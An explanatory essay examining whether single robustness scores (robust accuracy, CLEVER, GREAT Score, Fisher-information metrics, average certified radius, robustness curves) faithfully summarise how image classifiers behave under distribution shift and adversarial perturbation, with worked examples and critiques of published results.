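# Can a single robustness score summarise how a neural network behaves under distribution shift and adversarial inputs?

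## What would a single robustness score have to tell us?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its performance when its inputs change. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that a 2022 draft of the international quality standard for AI systems replaced "ability" with "degree" in its definition, and they read the change as a requirement that robustness be measurable. The same draft defines robustness over "any circumstances", but a measurement always happens under particular ones. A single robustness score, based on tests under a few conditions, therefore has to represent the model's behaviour under many others.

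The models in question are classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by passing the input through a stack of simple functions, whose adjustable numbers (the weights) a training algorithm sets from labelled examples. The last layer gives each label a probability, and the most probable label is the prediction. Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on labelled examples that played no part in training. For a classifier f and a test set S of n examples (x, y),

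acc(f) = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(x) = y],

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. The figure is an estimate of accuracy on all future inputs from the same source, and usually a tight one. With 10,000 test images, according to Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, sampling error amounts to about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence. The estimate holds only as long as the source stays the same.

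### Shift and attack

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The joint probability of inputs X and labels Y can be factored in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor changes. In covariate shift, the inputs P(X) change but their relation to the labels, P(Y|X), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change but each class looks the same as before, as when a pneumonia detector moves from a general ward to a lung clinic. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, after a recession begins, people whose income and debts used to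 be typical of borrowers who repay may become typical of those who default. Concept shift is perhaps the hardest to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a classifier estimates.

Researchers produce shifts for testing in two ways. They can make synthetic corruptions by using software to add noise, blur, fog or heavy compression to existing images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) did this with images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to create the ImageNet-C benchmark. Natural shifts come from collecting data elsewhere, later or in another way, without editing the images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used both kinds. Its synthetic shifts included 38 corruptions, and its natural shifts included a re-collected ImageNet test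 set, photographs of objects in varied scenes, and neighbouring video frames. Natural shifts are closer to what a model encounters in deployment, but researchers can't specify their contents in advance, whereas corruptions are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image.

In an attack, unlike a distribution shift, somebody chooses the change to cause an error. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes the classifier err while the correct label stays the same. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies such attacks as "evasion" and separates them from poisoning, which tampers with the training data or the model. The change has to be small, and its size is usually measured with an ℓp norm. Suppose an attacker changes only two features, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4. The change has size 2 in ℓ0, which counts changed features; 0.7 in ℓ1, which adds the changes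 up; 0.5 in ℓ2, the straight-line distance; and 0.4 in ℓ∞, the largest single change. A size limit of 0.4, called the perturbation budget ε, therefore allows this change under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2. In one of their tests, Taori and colleagues set the ℓ∞ budget for images at 2/255, so no colour value could move by more than two of its 255 steps.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of the attacker's problem. One is to find the smallest perturbation r such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x). The other is to find the r within a fixed size limit that most increases the model's loss, its training measure of error. Random noise is a much milder test than either. Most networks in practical use withstand noise of very large variance, yet for virtually any input a tiny perturbation in the right direction changes the prediction. A model can therefore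 look robust or fragile at the same distance from the same image, depending on whether the direction is random or chosen by an attacker.

The attacker's access to the system also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks lie in between. NIST says the main reason for white-box analysis is to test against a worst-case adversary, and it calls black-box attacks the most practical.

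### What goes into a score

A robustness score is a function R(f, D, T) that takes a model f, a dataset D and a test procedure T and returns one number. T specifies the corruptions and their severity, or the attack and its norm, budget and access to the model, along with the rule for combining the results. People tend to quote the score as a property of f, although it also depends on D and T. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, complain that papers often leave their concept of robustness implicit in the loss function or experimental protocol, and they trace several apparent contradictions in the literature to this habit.

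Their definitions of robustness differ in what they depend on. The average distance from a point to the nearest change of prediction, taken over the whole input space, depends only on the model. The probability that a realistic input has no differently classified neighbour within ε also depends on the input distribution, and a further class of definitions also needs the true labels. Tibo and colleagues insist that robustness be separate from accuracy, so a classifier that labels every input "cat" counts as maximally robust. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, would be 10% on a balanced ten-class test set.

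The two notions are related. Suppose a model is right on a share α of ordinary inputs, and a random perturbation changes its prediction with probability δ and the true label with probability η. Tibo and colleagues prove that accuracy on the perturbed inputs is at least α − η − δ. For example, a model with 90% accuracy whose predictions change 5% of the time under label-preserving noise is still at least 85% accurate on the noisy inputs. Calculating this bound requires the model's original accuracy as well as its 95% stability score.

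Even with D fixed, the choice of T can change which of two models counts as more robust. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first model, which loses far less accuracy, more robust. A user who only cares about errors after the shift would choose the second, because it is still slightly more accurate.

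### Three jobs

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as psychologists treat tests. On this view, a score is a measurement that supports a conclusion only with further assumptions, and different conclusions need different assumptions. A robustness score might be used to rank models, predict accuracy in a new setting, or decide whether a model meets a required standard. Evidence that the score works for one of these uses can be no evidence that it works for another.

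If the score is meant to rank models, we can test it by measuring its rank correlation with performance in the setting that matters. A common choice is Kendall's τ, which is the number of model pairs in the same order on both lists minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs (ignoring ties). It runs from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. For scale, *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, estimates a τ of about 0.86 between two independent benchmarks of 54 datasets each, which means that about 7% of model pairs swap places.

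We can measure how well a score predicts by the gap between forecast and outcome, in percentage points. In the invented example below, the owner of five models scores each by its accuracy on a corruption test and uses that score as a forecast of its accuracy at a new site.

| Model | Score (%) | Accuracy at the new site (%) | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| B | 85 | 55 | 30 |
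| C | 80 | 47 | 33 |
| D | 75 | 41 | 34 |
| E | 70 | 30 | 40 |

All ten pairs keep their order, so τ is 1, but the average miss is 33 points. An owner who only had to pick a model would rightly pick A, and would then see it err on 38% of inputs instead of the 10% expected from its score. Scores can also be close to the models' results but rank the models in reverse. If five models score 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84 and then reach 84, 83, 82, 81 and 80, the average miss is only 2.4 points, but τ is −1.

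Rankings tend to be less reliable when models are closely matched, so it helps to know how large a difference in score must be before we can trust it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark results for language models, reports numerical error and ranking separately for this reason. Its predictions put 88.0% of pairs in the right order when the true scores were at least two points apart, and 92.1% when they were at least five points apart.

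The table exaggerates a real pattern. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a standard network, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and that of the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The models' ranking hardly changed, though the top model fell to third. Fitting a line can correct such a forecast afterwards, and for ImageNet the line was roughly new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. But the fit needs labelled data from the new setting, which the score was meant to make unnecessary, and the same fit on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, gave a quite different line (slope 1.69, offset −72.7).

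Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested the ranking claim further on a dataset they made as unlike ImageNet as possible, with different classes and noisy labels from the web. Nine network designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, although their accuracies were about 40% to 60% on the new one and 57% to 85% on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet scores as evidence about rankings but distrust them as evidence about absolute error. I think that is right for accuracy, but I have one reservation about robustness. Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design from scratch on the new data, so their result concerns designs, while a buyer usually takes a network that is already trained and uses it in new conditions.

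A score can serve as a pass mark only if it guarantees that accuracy stays above some level under every condition in a stated set. A good ranking or a small average prediction error is not enough. If the owner of the five models had accepted every model with a score of 75 or more, four would have passed, and two of those would have been wrong more often than right at the new site. Attacks cannot provide the guarantee, because an attack that finds no error may have missed one, and a better attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues explain that adversarial testing gives upper bounds on robustness, while formal verification gives lower bounds, such as a certified radius, a distance around an input within which the prediction provably stays the same. For natural shifts, even defining the worst case is difficult, because nobody has a complete list of the conditions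 to include. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a decision rule built on scores must reflect the consequences of errors and treat subgroups fairly.

### Why want one number, and why doubt it

The best general argument for a single score is that people have to choose between models. The testbed of Taori and colleagues covers 204 models and 213 test conditions, so a full table of results would hold more than 43,000 accuracies. A hospital or carmaker that buys one model has ranked the candidates in some way, whether or not it wrote down how. A published score at least lets others criticise how the results were weighted, and lets suppliers compete on the same terms. Wang and colleagues call for standard certification or benchmarks for a similar reason, to make comparisons between models fair.

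Single scores have also helped organise research. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which in the late 1980s turned from grand promises about artificial intelligence to shared problems with public data and a score on unseen examples. On ImageNet, the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. It is hard to see how researchers could have noticed this progress, let alone used it to guide their work, if every model had come with a page of measurements with no common scale.

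An average can hide a model's failure under one condition. A model with 70% accuracy under noise, blur and fog alike has the same average as one with 95%, 95% and 20%, so the average doesn't show that the second is a worse choice for a car driven in fog. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) raises the general question of whether a benchmark's aggregate score represents performance across its parts. The average also depends on the proportions of inputs that the tester picked. A model that is right on 95% of one group of inputs and 60% of another scores 91.5% if the first group is nine times as large as the second, but 77.5% if the groups are equal in size.

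Taking the minimum accuracy across conditions instead of the average helps reveal when a model fails only in fog, and some scores now come in both versions. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) presents AURORA, a composite score for models of tabular data. One variant averages over all its perturbation methods, and a pessimistic one uses the strongest threat. But the minimum also loses information. A model with 20% accuracy under noise, blur and fog gets the same score as one whose accuracy drops to 20% only in fog.

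## How is resistance to attack reduced to one number?

Most scores for resistance to attack are based on Δ(x), the size in a chosen norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction for an input x. If the prediction is already wrong, Δ(x) = 0. Knowing Δ for every test image would give the model's accuracy under attack at every perturbation budget. Nobody can calculate Δ exactly for a large network, so each score requires a way to approximate it and a way to combine the values across inputs.

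### Robust accuracy and mean distance

In terms of Δ, robust accuracy at budget ε is

RA(ε) = (1/n) · Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) > ε].

Testers have to estimate robust accuracy with attacks, so Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a strong, standard test. Two of its four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes. They repeatedly move the image in the direction that raises a loss, and pull it back whenever the perturbation exceeds the allowed size. One raises the usual training loss. The other raises a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the scores of other classes, rescaled so that the overall size of the network's outputs doesn't matter. The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random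 square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this test. It runs AutoAttack on submitted models, using a standard test set and a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget, and ranks them by robust accuracy. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, studied 17 CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ2 list, where the budget is 0.5. The models' robust accuracies ranged from 66.09% to 82.32%.

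Robust accuracy does not measure how far an input's Δ is from the budget. An image with Δ = 0.49 counts the same as one that the model gets wrong without any attack, and an image with Δ = 0.51 counts the same as one with Δ = 5. The result therefore depends on the budget, and the ranking of two models can reverse as the budget grows. Robust accuracy also does not show which classes the failures come from.

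The mean minimal perturbation needs no budget:

Ω(f) = E[Δ(x)].

The mean of Δ, the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image, equals the area under the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. But a few images with a very large Δ can raise the mean even when many others are easy to attack. Suppose model A has Δ = 0.6 on eight images out of ten and misclassifies the other two without an attack, so their Δ is 0. Model B has Δ = 0.4 on five images and 2.0 on the other five. At a budget of 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 80% and B has 50%, yet B ranks higher on mean distance, with 1.2 to A's 0.48.

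A minimum-norm attack gives an upper estimate of Δ. The best known is the CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the original class still scores highest. Li and colleagues ran it on their 17 models, and their figures can be used to compare mean CW distance with RobustBench accuracy. The usual measure for this is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two measures. Here ρ is about 0.75. Some of the disagreement arises because Li and colleagues attacked 500 artificial images, while RobustBench uses real ones.

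### CLEVER

Attacks give only an upper bound on Δ. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore tried to estimate a lower bound without running any attack. Their score is called CLEVER, for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness.

It starts from the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities, known as logits. If the network predicts class c, an attacker who wants class j has to bring the gap f_c − f_j down to zero. When the gap is 6 and can't shrink by more than 3 per unit of distance, the attacker must move the image by at least 2 units. The greatest rate of change of a function is its Lipschitz constant. Weng and colleagues prove that no perturbation smaller than

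min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j

can change the prediction, where L_j is the Lipschitz constant of the gap to class j. The theorem holds for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, as long as the slope is measured in the matching norm ℓq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

L_j is hard to find because the steepest slope could be anywhere in a ball around the image, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. CLEVER estimates it by calculating the slope at 1,024 random points in the ball and keeping the largest. It does this 500 times, which takes 512,000 slope calculations for one image and one rival class. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, restricts the distribution of such maxima to three families, and only the reverse Weibull suits a quantity with a finite upper limit. CLEVER fits that distribution to the 500 maxima and uses the estimated upper limit as L_j. The score for the image is the gap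 divided by L_j, capped at the radius of the ball, which Weng and colleagues set to 5.

"Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks: An Extreme Value Theory Approach" compared CLEVER scores with the distances that attacks needed on 11 networks. On a plain CIFAR-10 network, the average CLEVER score was 0.072, and the CW attack changed predictions with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.195. The two measures agreed on the order of five of the six pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, and four of the six pairs of networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. CLEVER is meant to estimate a lower bound on the distance an attack needs, but the estimate was sometimes too high for individual images. When the attacker's target was the least likely class, CLEVER exceeded the ℓ2 distance of a successful CW attack on 25% of the images for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, and on 4% for two other ImageNet networks.

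### The gradient-masking dispute

Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Some defences cause gradient masking, which means they leave the network's slopes uninformative, so attacks that follow the slope fail even though adversarial perturbations still exist. Gradient masking makes attack-based estimates of Δ too high, and Goodfellow showed that it also makes CLEVER scores too high.

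The score can overstate robustness when a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values before the network sees the image. The network's output is then flat almost everywhere and jumps where a pixel's rounded value changes. Random points nearly always land on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so the estimate of L_j is close to zero. The score therefore rises to its cap, even though an attacker can still use the jumps.

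*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) is the CLEVER team's reply. Some defences mask gradients by saturating the function that turns logits into probabilities, but these don't affect CLEVER because it works on the logits. Other defences flatten the surface only in a small region around each image, and the paper argues that sampling many random points is likely to reach outside that region. It accepts that layers without a usable derivative, such as the rounding in the example, remain a concern, but treats them as a separate problem.

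The reply deals with several known ways of masking gradients, but it doesn't turn the estimate into a bound. The sampling scheme also has a weakness in high dimensions. Nearly all the volume of a 3,072-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so about 99.8% of points drawn evenly from an ℓ2 ball of radius 5 are more than 4.99 away from the image. The CW attack succeeded at a distance of about 0.2. CLEVER therefore estimates the steepest slope near the image almost entirely from points far beyond the distance at which the attack works.

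Weng and colleagues' results include a possible example of masking, in which a defence more than doubled the CLEVER score but barely changed the distance the CW attack needed. The defence was a bounded activation function, which goes flat above a set level, in an MNIST network. With the least likely class as the target, the network's average ℓ2 CLEVER score was 3.312, although CW needed a distance of only 2.349. Without the bound, the score was 1.257 and CW needed 2.377.

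### GREAT Score

Li and colleagues use a much cheaper formula, and they apply it to artificial images. A generative model G turns a random vector z into an image of a requested class y. The classifier gives each class a probability between 0 and 1, and the score is

GREAT = (1/n) · Σ √(π/2) · max{f_y(G(zᵢ)) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(G(zᵢ)), 0}.

GREAT Score measures how far the probability of the correct class exceeds that of the next most likely class, counts misclassified images as zero, averages the results across images and multiplies by about 1.25. Each image needs one pass through the classifier and no gradients. An outsider can therefore score a commercial system that returns only probabilities, as Li and colleagues did with six online services that classify faces by gender.

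GREAT Score is much faster to compute than AutoAttack. On one graphics card, AutoAttack took between 3.6 and 61 seconds per image, depending on the model, and GREAT Score took between 0.007 and 0.038 seconds. Li and colleagues report a speedup of up to 2,000 times, and their timings for individual models give speedups of roughly 450 to 1,800 times. At 61 seconds per image, AutoAttack would need about a week for the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set.

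The evidence on rankings is more mixed. With 500 generated images per model, GREAT Score's rank correlation with RobustBench on the 17 CIFAR-10 models was 0.66. Calibration raised it to 0.90. This step adjusts a "temperature" that makes the classifier's probabilities sharper or flatter, and Li and colleagues chose the temperature that brought the GREAT ranking closest to the ranking by CW distance. AutoAttack on the generated images had a correlation of only 0.73 with RobustBench, so 0.90 looks impressive.

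However, the calibrated version needs a CW attack on every generated image for every model, which cancels much of the saving. The result also depends heavily on how the network's outputs are converted to probabilities. Li and colleagues tried four designs for this step, each at its best temperature, and the correlation with RobustBench ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. They adopted the design that reached 0.90 and reported its result on the same 17 models. Testing it on new models would show how much of the agreement came from choosing the design that scored best on those 17.

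The ImageNet comparison covered five models and gave a rank correlation of 0.8, meaning that two pairs of neighbouring models were swapped between the rankings. (A caption in the paper gives 0.9, but the scores in the table yield 0.8.) A random ordering of five models would reach at least 0.8 about 7% of the time. The comparison was also between an ℓ2 score and ℓ∞ accuracies, because RobustBench had no ℓ2 list for ImageNet.

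Li and colleagues describe the score as the mean of a certified lower bound on Δ, but there is reason to doubt this. A lead in probability measures the classifier's confidence at one point, and the formula has no term for how quickly that confidence falls nearby. The proof uses a theorem that functions averaged over Gaussian noise change slowly. Here the noise goes into the generator, so the theorem limits the effect of a change to z. An attacker changes the finished image G(z), and the proof doesn't show that the same limit applies to that change.

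Weng and colleagues attacked a plain CIFAR-10 network and found an average attack distance of 0.195. GREAT Score would stay below that distance only if the network's average lead were under 0.16, and ordinary image classifiers are usually far more confident than that. Li and colleagues did find the score below the CW distance for all 17 models, but they had left out models with zero robust accuracy, which are the most likely to be both confident and fragile.

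The formula also can't give a score above 1.25, because a lead in probability can't exceed 1. Nine of the 17 calibrated scores fall between 1.199 and 1.216, although the average CW distances for the same nine models range from 1.29 to 1.94. The calibrated score may still order models well, but its size is a poor guide to how much more robust one model is than another.

### The Fisher-information metric

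A preprint by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, proposes another score that needs no attack. It measures how fast the whole set of predicted probabilities changes as the input moves. The Fisher information matrix at x is

F(x) = E[∇ log p(y|x) · ∇ log p(y|x)ᵀ],

where the average runs over labels y, weighted by the model's own probabilities. For a small perturbation r, the divergence between the old and the new predictions is approximately ½ rᵀF(x)r. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix, written ‖F(x)‖, therefore describes the most damaging direction. Zhang and colleagues average it over a dataset in two ways. R_norm is the mean of ‖F(x)‖, so lower means more robust, and R_spec is the mean of 1/‖F(x)‖, so higher means more robust.

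Zhang and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks. R_norm put them in the same order as an estimated Lipschitz constant and as CLEVER, and R_spec matched the order given by the success rate of the CW attack. All of these measures ranked VGG16 as the most robust and DenseNet121 as the least, but R_norm ranked the transformer ViT-B-16 above ResNet18, while R_spec ranked it below. However, the paper treats a lower CLEVER value as more robust, whereas a higher value is more robust in the original definition. The CLEVER values it reports behave like the slope that CLEVER divides by. With only four models, a random ranking also has a 1 in 24 chance of matching another perfectly.

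The two versions can disagree because R_spec is a mean of reciprocals, which depends mostly on the smallest values of ‖F‖. If ‖F‖ is 1 on each of two images, both averages are 1. If it is 0.001 on one image and 3 on the other, R_norm worsens to 1.5 while R_spec improves to about 500. VGG16's R_spec was 97,685.6, against 124.61 for ResNet18, which suggests that images with almost no measured sensitivity account for most of VGG16's average.

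Confidence affects this score too. Zhang and colleagues derive the approximation ‖F(x)‖ ≈ e^(−g)‖∇g‖², where g is the gap between the logits of the top two classes. Doubling all the logits leaves every prediction the same, for clean and perturbed inputs alike, so Δ does not change. But if g was 5 and its slope 1, ‖F‖ falls from 0.0067 to 0.00018, and the model looks 37 times less sensitive. CLEVER stays the same because the gap and the slope both double, while GREAT Score rises because the probabilities are sharper.

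R_norm also took nearly three times as long to calculate as the CW attack on 500 images with ResNet18. Zhang and colleagues propose using it as a diagnostic tool alongside attacks, which is more reasonable than using it to rank models.

### Why average certified radius fails

None of the scores above gives a dependable guarantee for a particular image. Randomised smoothing does, up to a small chosen probability of error. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. If the true share of copies with that label is p, and p is at least one half, then no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

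radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so p = 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28σ and p = 0.99 gives 2.33σ. The average certified radius is the mean of these radii over a test set, with zero for every image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong.

Researchers have relied heavily on average certified radius. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) surveyed papers at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customised the underlying model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based that claim on average certified radius without outperforming earlier methods at every radius.

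To see the problem, take a classifier that answers "cat" for every input, and test it on ten equally common classes. No noise can change its answer, so p is 1 for every image. A tester who has only N noisy copies can't know this for certain, and uses the lowest value of p that is compatible with N identical answers. With an allowed error probability of α, that value is α^(1/N). For the customary α = 0.001 the calculation goes as follows:

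| Noise samples N | Lower limit for p | Radius on cat images | Average over ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.381σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 0.435σ |

The classifier is wrong on 90% of the images in both rows, but its score is 14% higher in the second because the tester took more samples. At σ = 1, the score in the first row is already 71% of the 0.534 that Sun and colleagues report for a CIFAR-10 network that was trained with ordinary Gaussian noise and classifies 51.5% of images correctly.

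The paper's first theorem generalises the example. For any target M, a constant classifier can have an average certified radius above M if the number of noise samples, N, is large enough. With K classes, the most common one makes up at least 1/K of the data, so always answering with that class gives an average of at least σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))/K. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1, so Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) grows without limit.

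The average grows very slowly with the number of noise samples, though. Raising it to 1σ for ten classes would take about 10²⁴ samples per image, so adding samples is not a practical way to top a ranking. Increasing σ raises the average with far less computation. The constant classifier gives the same output whatever the noise, so at σ = 2.25 with 100,000 samples it would score 0.86, more than any CIFAR-10 model in the paper. Comparisons between models normally fix σ, which prevents this, but the average still can't be interpreted without σ and N.

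More ordinary sample sizes can also change which model scores higher. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that correctly labels 90% of each image's noisy copies, using two balanced classes and σ = 1. After the majority vote, the constant classifier is right on half the images and the other is right on all of them.

| Noise samples N | Always one class | 90% of copies right on every image |
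|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 samples, the constant classifier always scores higher. The other classifier cannot score above Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, while the constant one reaches 1.91 at 100,000 samples.

This happens because the radius rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The slope is about 2.5σ at p = 0.5 and exceeds 1,000σ very close to p = 1. Raising p adds nothing while it stays below 0.5. A researcher who wants a higher average therefore has good reason to work on images the model already handles well and give up on the hard ones.

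Sun and colleagues then raised the score in this way. They started with Gaussian training, which adds random noise to the training images, and after 60 or 70 of 150 passes through the CIFAR-10 data they discarded the images with p below 0.4 or 0.5. Of the remaining images, they showed the network those with a large radius more often. Finally, they used an attack to replace each noise sample with a nearby one of equal length that caused an error, so that the network could still learn from easy images. Their second theorem supports this last step by showing that Gaussian noise vectors of equal length are equally likely.

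At σ = 1, this procedure discarded 42% of the training images and reached an average of 0.844. The best earlier method, CAT-RS, had 0.815. At the two smaller noise levels the procedure roughly drew level with CAT-RS, and on ImageNet it recovered between 85% and 97% of the gains that the best earlier methods had made over Gaussian training. The results for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 show what the average leaves out:

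| Accuracy certified at radius | Gaussian training (%) | Sun and colleagues' procedure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7 | 59.3 |
| 0.25 | 57.6 | 54.8 |
| 0.50 | 45.7 | 49.6 |
| 1.00 | 23.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.75 | 4.8 | 23.0 |

The average certified radius rose from 0.562 to 0.760, while the share of images classified correctly fell by more than nine points. Earlier methods show the same pattern, with more images at both extremes of p than under Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has improved at large radii, and an owner who expects large perturbations would want the second column. In the paper's separate tests of each step, discarding hard images without the other two changes slightly improved accuracy even at radius zero when σ = 0.5, but lowered it by almost five points when σ = 1.

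Sun and colleagues recommend against using the average. When σ can vary but N and α are fixed, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each of several radii. When N and α vary too, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test images, estimated with a large N such as 100,000. Users can then calculate certified accuracy for their own N and α without running the model again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires p of at least 0.81. For Sun and colleagues' model, p is above that level on 31.6% of images, so that is its expected certified accuracy.

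Under this proposal, one model is better than another only if it has a larger share of images above every value of p from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs of models therefore cannot be ranked. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' own model has the highest average certified radius of the seven they compare, but the worst results where p is below 0.75.

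## Does the ranking hold when the attack changes?

RobustBench ranks models under one norm, one perturbation budget and one fixed set of attacks. A real attacker may make larger changes, search harder for a harmful one, or alter the image in a way the norm doesn't describe. Any of these can lower a model's robust accuracy. The ranking would hold if all models lost about the same amount, so whether it holds depends on how much the losses differ between models.

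### A larger budget

A robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget, starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and never rises, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves as a fuller description than a figure at one budget. (They plotted the error rate, so their curves rise where these fall.)

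Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that two classifiers' robustness curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of perturbation budgets with no budget in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the second is more robust at every budget in the second set. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate on unperturbed inputs.

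Testing two classifiers with different sets of attack budgets can reverse their ranking. A budget is the maximum distance an attacker can move an input. For example, take ten inputs on a number line, where those below −5 belong to one class and those above 5 to the other. Classifier A switches between the classes at −5, and classifier B switches at 5. Two inputs are at −6.5, two at −8.5, one at 5.5, two at 7.5 and three at 20. An attacker can make A misclassify the inputs at −6.5 by moving them 1.5 to the right, but would have to move them 11.5 to make B misclassify them. Across all ten inputs, A makes fewer errors than B at budgets of 1 and 3, but more at budgets of 2 and 4.

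| Budget | Robust accuracy of A (%) | Robust accuracy of B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 70 |

To add another reversal, one places two more inputs slightly further out, next to the switching point of whichever classifier has to fall behind.

The theorem means that tests at a few attack budgets can't determine how models rank at all the others. It doesn't show how often real networks change rank between budgets. Large leads are harder to reverse than small ones. Since accuracy never rises as the budget grows, a model that is 30 points ahead must lose at least 60 points to end up 30 behind.

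Risse and colleagues found reversals when they compared four robust training methods on small CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers. The adversarially trained network, which learned from attacked images, ranked first at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 with 62% robust accuracy, third at 4/255 with 32%, and last at 8/255 with 8%. A network trained to minimise a provable upper limit on its loss ranked third at 1/255 with 57%, but first at 4/255 with 43% and at 8/255 with 27%. All three budgets were in common use at the time, but 12 of the 22 adversarial robustness papers that Risse and colleagues collected from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

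The curves can also reveal overfitting to the budget used in training. For networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), the slope of the curve changed near that budget, possibly because training had moved the decision boundary just past that distance from many images. Moving the boundary there improves the score at that budget but may do little for robustness beyond it.

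*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates stronger networks, using 20 published models for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. It measures robustness curves for each model in the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms on 1,000 test images, and also ranks the models by AutoAttack at ten perturbation budgets. Across those budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all 10 ImageNet models shifted by at least two under ℓ∞.

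These counts include both ends of the budget range. At very small budgets, the models rank nearly as they do on ordinary accuracy. Most models score close to zero at very large budgets, so a handful of images can determine several places in the ranking.

To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues rank models by the whole curve. For every image, they record the largest Δ that any model in the pool achieves, where Δ is again the size of the smallest successful perturbation. Together these values describe an imaginary best model, which they call the defence frontier. The Defense Optimality Index of a model f is

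DOI(f) = area under the curve of f / area under the curve of the frontier.

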